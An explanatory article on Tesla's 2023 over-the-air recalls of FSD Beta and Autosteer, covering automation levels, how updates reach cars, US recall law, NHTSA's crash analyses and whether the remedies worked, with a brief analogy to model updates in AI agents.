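# Over-the-air updates that change what an automation feature does after sale

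## What is an automation feature, and how can an update change it after sale?

Many cars now on sale can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey while a person sits at the wheel. Carmakers sell these features under names such as Autosteer, which keeps a Tesla in its lane, or Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), which also works on city streets. Software controls how the features behave, and the carmaker can replace it over the internet years after the sale. An overnight update may leave a feature's name and controls unchanged but make it take a junction differently, or sound a warning sooner when the driver looks away.

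In 2023, Tesla used over-the-air updates to change two automation features under US recall law, FSD Beta in February and Autosteer in December. Tesla classes both as Level 2 on a scale that engineers created to describe how a person and a machine share the driving.

### Features, levels and what the human has to do

The scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE is an association of engineers, and following its document is voluntary. The scale has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the machine does all the driving, anywhere a typical human could drive).

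An automation feature here means a named function that does part or all of the driving under stated conditions and keeps doing it as traffic changes. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it intervenes only briefly. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of what the car in front does.

Automation levels apply to individual features, so the common phrase "a Level 2 car" is imprecise. One car may have a Level 2 feature for the highway and a Level 4 feature for parking, and the level at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

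The maker also designs each feature for particular operating conditions, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which J3016 calls the "operational design domain". These conditions are separate from the level, so two features can both be Level 2 even if one works only on motorways and the other in town. For that reason, SAE International holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both the level and the conditions, though people tend to give only the level.

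Three of the levels matter most here, and they differ mainly in what they ask of the person in the driver's seat.

At Level 2, the feature steers and controls speed at the same time. The human must supervise it constantly, watching the road, spotting hazards the feature misses and taking over at once when necessary. By definition, there are some events the feature cannot recognise or respond to. Tesla classifies Autosteer as Level 2 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), a defect notice published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla also classifies FSD Beta as Level 2 in *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners about the February recall.

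At Level 3, the feature does all the driving within its operating conditions, and the human may stop watching but has to stay ready to take over. If a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it alerts the human and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The human must then take the wheel.

At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If the feature reaches the limit of its operating conditions, or something breaks, it brings the car to a safe stop without help. The person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger and can be asleep.

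A feature fits the definition of Level 3 or Level 4 only if its maker also designed it not to work outside its operating conditions. Level 2 has no such requirement, so a Level 2 feature may still work outside them. For example, Tesla designed Autosteer, when used on its own, for controlled-access highways, but the notice to NHTSA provides for extra checks when drivers use it elsewhere.

The safety of a Level 2 feature therefore depends on the attention of the person supervising it, and people's attention drifts. The usual countermeasure is driver monitoring, which means the sensors, alerts and lockouts that check whether the driver is supervising. Examples include a camera pointed at the face, a chime, and a rule that switches the feature off after repeated warnings. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, but the definition of Level 2 does not mention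 it. Two Level 2 features can have very different monitoring, and a single feature's monitoring can change from year to year.

The maker decides a feature's J3016 level, which describes the intended division of work between the human and the feature. An outsider cannot work out the level by watching the car, because it depends on the role that the design and instructions give the human. A driver who ignores the road while a Level 2 feature is on is negligent but is still the driver. J3016 sets no performance requirements, so the level does not measure how well the feature does its share of the work.

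### How an update reaches a car

An over-the-air update is new software sent to a product by radio or internet, without a workshop visit. Tesla's owner documents describe the process in some detail, so its cars are the example here.

An update begins with a build, a finished package of software with a version number. Version 2023.44.30 carried the first batch of the December 2023 Autosteer changes. A package can have two numbers, one for the vehicle software and one for the driving software within it. According to *Update 2023.12.10* (2023) on Not a Tesla App, an unofficial website that republishes Tesla's release notes, vehicle software 2023.12.10 contained FSD Beta 11.3.6, which Tesla had already released on an older version of the vehicle software. The driving software can stay the same while the rest of the car's software changes, and an owner who gives "the version" of a car may be giving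 either number.

Tesla releases updates in stages. FSD Beta 11.3 went first to selected employees, according to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11.3 Release Notes*. Once a version is ready for customers, Tesla still chooses which cars get it and when, so two identical cars can be running different versions of the same feature. Owners have a little influence over the timing. *Software Updates*, a chapter of Tesla's Model Y manual, describes a setting that lets them choose "Advanced" to get more releases sooner, or "Standard" to get releases after other people have installed them. Tesla does not send updates on request.

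The download normally starts by itself over Wi-Fi, although Tesla sometimes uses the mobile network, and the owner can drive while it runs. For installation, the car has to be parked, and nobody can drive it until installation ends. According to the manual, some updates take about 30 minutes to install and others take longer; the Tesla recall letter gives a range of 20 to 60 minutes. A clock icon on the touchscreen lets the owner start installation at once or pick a time. Owners can also turn on automatic installation, which updates the car at 2 a.m. if it is parked at home with more than 10 per cent of its charge left.

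Owners' control over updates varies by maker. According to Volvo Cars' *Over-the-air updates*, Volvo asks about automatic downloads when the owner first sets up the car, and an owner who declines is asked for consent each time. A Tesla owner can postpone an installation, but the update screen stays until the update is installed, some features may become inaccessible, and the warranty does not cover harm caused by leaving the software out of date. Tesla does not let owners return to an earlier version, so an owner who finds that a feature has become worse at something can only stop using it or wait for the next release.

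After an update is installed, the touchscreen shows release notes, which list what has changed. Tesla urges owners to read all of them because they may contain safety information or new operating instructions. Tesla's *About this Owner Information* gives the release notes precedence wherever they conflict with the manual. The instructions for supervising a feature can therefore change along with the feature, and a driver who learned them from the manual at the time of purchase may be following old ones. Countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a United Nations rule on vehicle software updates, also expect the maker to be able to tell users about an update before it is installed, including its purpose and any changes to the vehicle's functions.

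### What an update can alter

An update can change how an automation feature drives the car. The remedy in the February 2023 recall was an update that changed how FSD Beta carried out certain manoeuvres, and the letter told owners to check for version 2022.45.10 or later. Owners could not have seen from the outside of the car whether they had it.

An update can also change the conditions in which a feature operates, as well as which sensor data it uses and how. With version 11.3, Tesla made FSD Beta available on highways, where cars had been using separate software. According to the release notes on Not a Tesla App, that software was more than four years old, and several of its networks each processed a single frame from one camera. The new networks combined video from several cameras, with no change to the cameras themselves.

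An update can also change driver monitoring and alerts, which were the main focus of the December 2023 recall. Such changes continued after the recall. Not Tesla App's *2025.14 Updates* lists "Vision-Based Attention Monitoring" among the changes in a 2024 release. This kind of update can make the feature safer or more dangerous without changing the steering or braking, because avoiding a crash at Level 2 depends partly on the driver.

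An update cannot add a camera or a radar, so a car's hardware limits what new software can do. Under the December notice to NHTSA, the additional controls depended on each vehicle's hardware, and the same recall therefore did not have quite the same effect on every car.

For example, the owner of a Model 3 built in 2019 with Autosteer might install version 2023.44.30 in December 2023. The table shows what the update does, according to Tesla's description of the remedy. The exact set of new controls would depend on the car's hardware.

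| Aspect of the car | Effect of the update |
|---|---|
| Hardware | None |
| Name of the feature | None: still Autosteer |
| Automation level | None: still Level 2 |
| Driver's duty | None: hands on the wheel, attention on the road |
| Visual alerts | More prominent |
| Switching Autosteer on and off | Simpler |
| Checks on the driver | More of them: on switching the feature on, when using it away from controlled-access highways, and on the approach to traffic controls |
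| Repeated failure to supervise | Eventual suspension from using Autosteer |

Anyone who knew only the first four rows would think it was the same product. The name alone could not distinguish the defective product from the repaired one, so the notice identifies the defective component as the vehicle software and specifies "all versions of Autosteer" that precede those with the remedy.

### Recall, self-certification and type approval

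Three legal terms govern what regulators can do about all this.

In US law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect together with a free remedy. Once a manufacturer determines that such a defect exists, it must tell the regulator within five working days, according to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025), and must also notify owners and dealers. The agency can order a recall if the manufacturer does not act. The remedy can be an over-the-air update, so a recall does not always require taking the car to a garage.

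Under the US system of self-certification, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards and can sell it without prior approval from any authority. The regulator acts afterwards if something is wrong. The declaration appears on a label in the car. For ordinary vehicles, it refers to the standards "in effect on the date of manufacture", and later updates do not change that date.

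Type approval is the system, used in Europe and many other places, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle or system before sale. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes it in *What is Vehicle Type Approval?* as confirmation that production samples will meet specified performance standards. The authority keeps a record of the product's specification and, the agency says, "only that specification is approved". This is harder to apply to an automation feature than to a headlamp, because the maker may rewrite the feature after sale.

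### The same situation in AI agents

AI agents have a similar structure. An AI agent is a product in which a language model takes actions with software tools over many steps. A programming agent, for example, reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again. The agent consists of the model, which is a trained network that chooses each action, and surrounding software that gives the model its task and carries out the actions. The user also sets a permission mode, which determines what the agent may do without the user's approval. A cautious mode might require approval for every edit, and a looser one only for commands that reach outside the project. Like an automation level, the permission mode describes how work is divided between a person and a machine. The developer can replace the model without changing the product name, the screen or the user's chosen mode. A user who chose the looser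 mode after watching one model for a month may then be giving the same freedom to a model they have never watched.

A regulator approves a feature, a maker assigns it a level, or a user chooses a permission mode based on a particular version. When an update replaces that version but keeps the same label, how much can anyone infer from the label about the new version?

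## What did the February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving Beta change?

On 15 February 2023, Tesla notified NHTSA of a safety defect in every version of FSD Beta released by then. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars, built between September 2016 and January 2023, that had FSD Beta or were due to receive it. Tesla estimated that 100 per cent of them had the software defect, but said that they rarely drove badly.

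The defect was that, in four situations, FSD Beta could break traffic laws or go against local driving customs "before some drivers may intervene". FSD Beta was a Level 2 feature both before and after the recall, so it relied on the driver to catch its mistakes. Catching a mistake takes time, especially when the car fails to do something, such as brake.

### The four behaviours

NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Full Self-Driving Software May Cause Crash* (2023), described the four behaviours more bluntly than Tesla had. Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10* lists what the company changed about each one.

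According to NHTSA, FSD Beta could drive through some junctions "without due caution" on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been showing for a while and will soon turn red. It is hard for a supervising driver to correct this. At 40 mph, a driver who waits one second to see whether the car will brake has about 18 metres less in which to stop, and braking late may leave the car in the middle of the junction. After the update, the software based its decision to stop or go on estimates of how hard the car would have to brake, how long it would take to enter and clear the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red.

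Tesla and NHTSA described the problem at stop signs differently. Tesla referred to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly at an empty junction, which suggests that the car stopped but only briefly. NHTSA said the car could enter the junction "without coming to a complete stop". A car about to roll through a stop sign slows down much like one about to stop, so the driver may not notice the difference until the car is already moving into the junction. That matters most when the cameras have missed a cyclist or another car. As a remedy, Tesla changed how the car slowed on the approach, to make the manoeuvre "feel more perceptible and natural". The release notes contain nothing about a complete stop or a minimum time at the line.

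FSD Beta could also respond too little to a change in the speed limit, or fail to allow properly for the driver's own speed setting. Drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by a fixed number of miles per hour or by a percentage. A fixed offset of 10 mph would put a car about 15 per cent over the limit in a 65 mph zone, but 40 per cent over in a 25 mph zone. Nothing sudden happens when a car enters a slower zone too fast, so a driver who has missed the sign may not realise that the speed needs correcting.

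Tesla removed the fixed offset and kept the percentage. It also made the car react earlier to the speed signs it detected, and added a glow behind the speed limit icon when the set speed was more than 50 per cent above the detected limit. Drivers could still set the car to exceed the speed limit, and in a 30 mph zone the glow would appear only at settings above 45 mph.

The last behaviour was going straight on from a turn-only lane. The driver and everyone else at the junction, including a driver in the next lane, may expect the car to turn until it is already in the junction. After the update, FSD Beta treated the move as a lane change and used the indicator. That gives other drivers some warning, but the release notes do not indicate that FSD Beta would stop making the move.

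### How the recall came about

NHTSA was already investigating Tesla's automation features. *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) reports that the agency found the four problems in its own tests and concluded that they created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety".

On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla its concerns and asked it to file a recall notice. Over the following days, they met repeatedly to discuss the concerns and Tesla's proposed over-the-air changes. On 7 February, Tesla decided on what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It did not explain in the notice which part it rejected. In its letter to owners, Tesla did not mention the disagreement and stated that it "has decided that a defect" related to safety exists. The NHTSA database entry reproduced in Justia's *TESLA MODEL S 2019* (2023)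 lists the agency's defects office as the initiator.

Tesla had found 18 warranty claims, received between May 2019 and September 2022, that might relate to the four behaviours, and it knew of no injuries or deaths. The claims are weak evidence either way, because owners make them when something seems to need repair, and a driver who brakes in time at a yellow light has no reason to make one. Some of the claims may not concern FSD Beta, since the earliest dates from more than a year before October 2020, when Tesla released the first version named in its recall filings.

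### A defect that arrived after the factory

Two entries in the notice show how poorly a form designed for car parts fits this kind of product.

Tesla described the defective component as "all versions of FSD Beta" before the one with the remedy. A maker that recalls a brake hose can often limit the recall to a supplier's batch or a few weeks of production. Tesla did not identify a version in which the four behaviours first appeared, or one that was free of them. By then it had been updating FSD Beta for more than two years, so the recall applied to a long series of different programs released under one name.

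The other entry concerns how Tesla had corrected the fault in production. Tesla answered "N/A" because it did not install FSD Beta on new cars at the factory. Cars received the software later, and some of the 362,758 recalled cars had yet to receive it. A car built in 2016 could acquire the defect years after Tesla had certified it. Production dates alone could not identify the affected cars, so Tesla also used its records of each car's configuration and software.

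The same arrangement made it easy to stop the defect from spreading. *Tesla Won't Ship FSD Beta To New Owners* (Loveday, 2023) quoted Tesla as saying it had paused FSD Beta for people who had opted in but not yet received it. Owners who already had the feature could keep using it, according to *Breaking down Tesla's Full Self Driving recall* (Wessling, 2023). For several weeks, then, Tesla left software running in existing users' cars that it considered unfit for new users.

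### How the remedy reached the cars

Tesla began sending out the remedy on 6 March 2023, 40 days after NHTSA's request, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. It came in FSD Beta 11.3.1, part of vehicle software 2022.45.10. Only a few testers got it at first, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla releases FSD Beta 11.3.1 to public testers*. Tesla said the remedy would be in all later releases containing the feature.

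Cars with an NVIDIA Tegra processor, an older type of chip, had to wait for the remedy. Tesla told their owners in an interim letter that it was "not yet available" and that they did not need to do anything. Tesla did not ask them to stop using FSD Beta in the meantime. In May 2026, Tesla's recall page still described the remedy as unavailable for these cars, though the company may not have updated the page.

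The completion rate that month was 96.5 per cent, according to *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, a web page that republishes recall data from the US Department of Transportation. That leaves about 12,700 cars without a recorded remedy. The figure does not separate the Tegra cars from those whose owners never installed the update. The completion rate measures only whether a car has the new software, not how well that software handles a yellow light.

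### What the documents leave out

Tesla described the changes but published no test results, before-and-after error rates, or thresholds, such as the latest point at which the car may enter an intersection on yellow, in either the notice or the release notes. Tesla entered "NR", for "not reported", in the notice's field for the cause of the defect. In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA asked for an amended filing with a description of the programme for remedying the defect.

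Tesla did publish figures for other parts of the same release. The release notes for 11.3.1, as recorded by the tracking site Teslascope, list a 15 per cent improvement in detecting vehicles that cut in close by and a 12 per cent reduction in cases where the software wrongly took the vehicle ahead to be parked. Tesla could evidently measure such changes, but owners could not learn from the recall documents how much less often their cars would now run a stop sign.

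Version 11.3.1 combined the recall remedy with other changes, including the move to highways and harder acceleration during lane changes in dense traffic. Owners who wanted the remedy had to accept those changes too. Even with good crash data from before and after March 2023, it would be hard to separate the effect of the recall from that of the other changes.

Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted at the time that software could fix all four problems. He told Krisher that cameras miss a lot, and that Tesla would have fixed the problems long before if it could. He also questioned whether NHTSA would require tests before Tesla sent out the update. The agency replied that it works closely with carmakers on remedies "to ensure adequacy", which leaves open whether anyone outside Tesla tested the update.

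One of the four behaviours has since been reported again. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by an estimated 2.9 million Teslas equipped with FSD Beta or its successor, FSD (Supervised). The evidence in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) includes six complaints, four crash reports and one media report of cars going straight from turn-only lanes or turning from lanes meant for going straight. These reports suggest that a behaviour named in a recall can persist or recur in later software. They do not prove that the 2023 remedy failed, because Tesla had released many versions in between.

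NHTSA is also asking whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla to list every modification related to the violations, with evidence of any "expected and/or actual reductions" in how often they occur. If Tesla had published such evidence in 2023, owners could have judged the recall remedy for themselves.

### Two earlier recalls

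Tesla had already recalled software in FSD Beta cars twice, and it was more specific both times.

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla released an update that introduced a fault, version 2021.36.5.2, to drivers testing FSD Beta. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update could break communication between two onboard chips when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of them was asleep. The networks that process video then ran unevenly and could give wrong speeds for other vehicles, which led to false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

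Customers began reporting this the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to an earlier version, or did both. Some drivers were briefly without a safety system because of an update they had accepted the night before. Engineers reproduced the fault and found its cause that evening, tested a new version overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on the recall on Tuesday, after the remedy had started to reach cars.

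When Tesla filed the notice on 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the new version. The amended December notice covers 11,728 cars, all updated by 12 November. Tesla had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes. The case shows both the danger and the usefulness of over-the-air updates, since the same system that spread a braking fault overnight delivered a correction within two days. It helped that the fault was a clear malfunction with a cause that engineers could reproduce.

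The recall of early 2022 removed a "rolling stop" function that Tesla had deliberately added to FSD Beta in an October 2020 update. The function let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for it, including that the driver had enabled the function, that the car detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, and that every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

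Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, which had been available for about 15 months. Tesla decided on the recall the day after the second meeting. The recall affected 53,822 cars, and an update switched the function off in those that installed it. NHTSA wrote in *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) that the function increased the risk of a crash. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", Insurance Journal (2022) reported. He later objected to the word "recall" for such updates.

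An outsider could check the 2022 remedy fairly easily, because the update was supposed to remove a function with a known speed limit and known conditions. The 2023 recall adjusted judgements that FSD Beta still had to make at every junction, and Tesla published no comparable figures for them. One of the four problems in the 2023 recall again involved stop signs, a year after Tesla had removed the rolling stop. The 2023 notice does not indicate whether the car was still rolling through them for some other reason or had begun to do so under newer software.

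## What did the December 2023 recall of Autosteer change, and did it work?

On 12 December 2023, ten months after the FSD Beta recall, Tesla notified NHTSA of a defect in 2,031,220 cars with Autosteer, some built as early as October 2012. The problem was with the controls meant to prevent misuse by drivers, which include driver monitoring, and not with how Autosteer steered. Tesla accepted in its notice that "the prominence and scope of the feature's controls may not be sufficient" to prevent that misuse.

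A remedy for that kind of defect works only if people behave differently afterwards. Finding out whether two million drivers now watch the road is much harder than testing whether a car stops at a yellow light.

### Hands on the wheel, eyes elsewhere

The recall grew out of PE21-020, an investigation that NHTSA opened on 13 August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot ran into emergency vehicles that had stopped while responding to earlier crashes. Autopilot is Tesla's name for Autosteer used with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists 11 such crashes, with 17 injuries and one death, and puts the number of cars under investigation at about 765,000.

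By June 2022, NHTSA had examined 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. All happened on controlled-access highways, the roads Tesla designed Autosteer for. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 250 metres in that time. Yet in the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

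Those 11 drivers were mostly doing what the car's monitoring required. All had their hands on the wheel, according to the cars' data. Nine received no alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those received none during that stretch of Autopilot use. The monitoring checked for hands on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at something else.

Tesla later said in the recall notice that the driver is the operator of the car and must stay attentive and ready to intervene at all times. On that view, a driver who looks away is misusing a feature that works as intended. The recall is based on NHTSA's view that misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable, and that the way a car keeps its driver supervising is part of the car's safety.

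### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

On 8 June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. It then reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489. In most of those, the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. The 489 also include 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, which the agency counted separately. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups.

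In 211 of the 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These included all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

In another 145 crashes, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road, and left the lane almost at once. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

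For 109 of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and at least ten in 19 of those 59. In a larger set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the site and the car, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

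A collection of crashes can show that the old monitoring let some drivers stay inattentive long enough to hit things in plain view. It can't show how often that happened, and it leaves out every occasion when an inattentive driver looked up in time. NHTSA acknowledged that it did not know the crash rate. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags fired in only 18 per cent of the crashes US police recorded in 2021.

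NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". In the other cars it tested, a driver could adjust the steering by hand, and lane-centring paused and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In its notice, Tesla described the design more favourably, saying that Autosteer already used several controls to check on the driver, would not start in unsuitable conditions, and could warn the driver or restrict the car's speed when conditions got worse.

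NHTSA and Tesla discussed the findings from 16 October to 4 December 2023. The next day, Tesla decided on a voluntary recall "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, again without agreeing with the agency's analysis. Tesla had found nine warranty claims that might be related. When NHTSA closed the investigation, EA22-002, on 25 April 2024, it said its analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion in the recall notice. The two did align on the description of the defect, but NHTSA's statement leaves out Tesla's objection to the reasoning behind it.

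### The five parts of the remedy

Tesla began sending out the remedy in December 2023 with version 2023.44.30. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, told them that their cars were safe to drive and that the remedy would not disable Autosteer. The remedy was meant to "further encourage" drivers to supervise. The company's notice had only outlined the changes, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists them as five items.

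On the Model 3 and Model Y only, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention warning and moved it higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's line of sight.

Tesla added an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk instead of two. This made a feature that people were misusing easier to start, but it also changed how the feature stops. With the single pull enabled, a driver who turns the wheel too hard cancels both Autosteer and cruise control, and the car slows enough for the driver to feel that it has stopped driving itself. With the double pull, the car may continue at the same speed.

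On roads that are not controlled-access highways, the recall made the car stricter about the driver's attention when approaching traffic controls such as lights and stop signs. Tesla did not block Autosteer on those roads, and the stricter check does not help at junctions without traffic controls.

Some drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they started Autopilot, so Tesla increased the monitoring just after it was switched on. Tesla later changed how sensitive this check was and how long it sampled the driver's behaviour. NHTSA's letter does not specify whether the check became stricter or more lenient.

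Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose Autopilot for a week. A driver can get a strike for letting the alerts escalate or for needing frequent warnings. Three strikes lead to a "strikeout", in which the car forces Autopilot off. The suspension follows three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. Taken literally, that allows nine strikes in some cars and fifteen in others before the suspension.

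These changes address some of the crashes better than others. The single pull addresses the 111 crashes in which drivers had cancelled Autosteer by accident. Of the 55 that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override, so an immediate and obvious slowdown could plausibly have helped. But Tesla left the option off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again just as easily. NHTSA's testers were able to change the setting while driving.

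The remedy does very little to address the 145 crashes on slippery roads. None of its five items restricts Autosteer in wet conditions, and even an attentive driver has little time to react when the car leaves its lane almost immediately.

The recall's effect on frontal crashes is harder to judge. Larger warnings and strike-based suspensions affect only drivers whom the monitoring flags as inattentive, and most of the drivers in the emergency-vehicle crashes had satisfied the monitoring until the last minute. To reach drivers like them, the car would have to detect inattention that it had previously missed. Tesla tightened its checks just after Autopilot starts and near traffic controls, but that doesn't cover a driver half an hour into a motorway journey. However, Tesla described its list of changes as incomplete, and NHTSA asked whether the remedy had also changed how the car uses the cabin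 camera, which can check where a driver is looking.

### Two million installations

Tesla sent the remedy first to cars with a cabin camera and one of its two newer driving computers, Hardware 3.0 or 4.0. Cars without the camera or with older computers got it later. New cars came with the software starting on 7 December 2023, before Tesla filed the notice.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives the number of cars Tesla counted as remedied at the end of each quarter. The percentages here are shares of the 2,031,220 recalled cars.

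| Quarter | Cars remedied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| April to June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| July to September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| October to December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| January to March 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98.4% |
| April to June 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% |
| July to September 2025 | 2,005,634 | 98.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

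The recall succeeded in delivering the software. Nine in ten cars had the remedy within four months, and fewer than 24,000 still lacked it after two years.

As in the February recall, though, the completion rate counts only installations. Unlike a new brake hose, the Autosteer remedy depends on how the driver responds to it. The owner of a remedied car may never have enabled the single-pull setting, and the check that runs after Autosteer is switched on may differ from the version Tesla first released.

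A later recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, shows even more clearly that installing an update does not guarantee that it works. Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses, and the company finished updating the software on every affected vehicle on 17 November 2025. But NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, and in 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

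### Crashes after the update

NHTSA opened another investigation of Autosteer, recall query RQ24009, on the day it closed EA22-002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the main reasons: crashes in cars with the remedy, the results of the agency's preliminary tests, and the part of the remedy that owners had to switch on and could reverse. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left some related updates out of the recall.

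NHTSA found 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, none with a recorded injury or death. Comparing NHTSA's counts from before the recall with those in its letter to Tesla shows that these crashes included all three types from the earlier investigation.

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2023 | With the remedy, to spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something in the car's path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
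| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crash types is almost the same before and after the remedy. This could mean that the remedy did nothing, or that it reduced all three types by a similar proportion. With only 20 crashes, the similarity could also easily be chance. The count is still enough to rule out that the remedy eliminated any of the three types.

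A comparison over time looks better for Tesla, but the two periods are hard to compare. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types from August 2022 to August 2023, or roughly 17 a month. The 20 crashes after the update occurred over about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. The remedy reached the cars gradually, however, so far fewer updated cars were on the road in December than in April. The later count was also preliminary. Neither figure accounts for the miles people drove with Autopilot on. If suspensions or extra warnings led them to use it less, crashes could fall without the feature becoming any safer per mile.

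Tesla had the records needed for a fairer comparison, and NHTSA asked for them. The request covered weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and the number of hands-on-wheel warnings, strikes and suspensions. For each crash, NHTSA asked which software the car had and how long before impact the last warning came. Because some cars had to wait for the remedy, analysts could compare crash rates in updated and non-updated cars over the same weeks. They would have to allow for hardware differences, since the cars that waited mostly had older computers or no cabin camera.

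The agency also asked whether Tesla had calculated how many crashes each part of the remedy should prevent, and whether it had tested the changes on human participants. As in February, other software changes would make even good figures hard to interpret. One update outside the recall was meant to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning, so a fall in wet-road crashes might have nothing to do with the remedy.

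Individual crashes are no easier for outsiders to assess. On 14 April 2025, a 2024 Model Y ran off Interstate 35 in Missouri and hit a guardrail, killing its 64-year-old driver. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. According to that report, the system was engaged and the car had been travelling at 73 mph in a 70 mph zone. The car probably had the remedied software, because Tesla had been installing it in new cars since December 2023 and nearly all the recalled cars had it by the time of the crash. But Tesla redacted the account of what happened, along with other fields, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether the car warned the driver or whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

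### A test with the camera covered

NHTSA also tested cars with the recall update at its Vehicle Research and Test Center. With the cabin camera obscured, testers found no difference between the old and updated software in when the sequence of driver warnings began.

This is the most direct evidence on the monitoring, and it is unfavourable to the remedy. If a car with its cabin camera covered starts its warnings no earlier than it did before the recall, a driver who wants to avoid supervision can undo part of the benefit in seconds with a piece of tape. The result may also matter for cars built without a cabin camera, although Tesla could have set different rules for those.

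However, NHTSA called the test preliminary and gave no timings, number of runs or road conditions. The test concerned when the warnings began, so the suspensions and larger text might still have worked as intended. The letter contains no results with the camera uncovered, which is presumably how most people drive, so the test would not have detected any improvement in monitoring for those drivers.

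Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies the safety of automated driving, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that the letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems, and that Tesla had been trying to pacify NHTSA. The letter justifies doubts about the remedy, but a count of 20 crashes and one preliminary test are not enough to establish that the recall achieved little. Tesla's stated motive, to resolve the investigation while disagreeing with NHTSA's analysis, is compatible with Koopman's claim that it was trying to pacify the agency.

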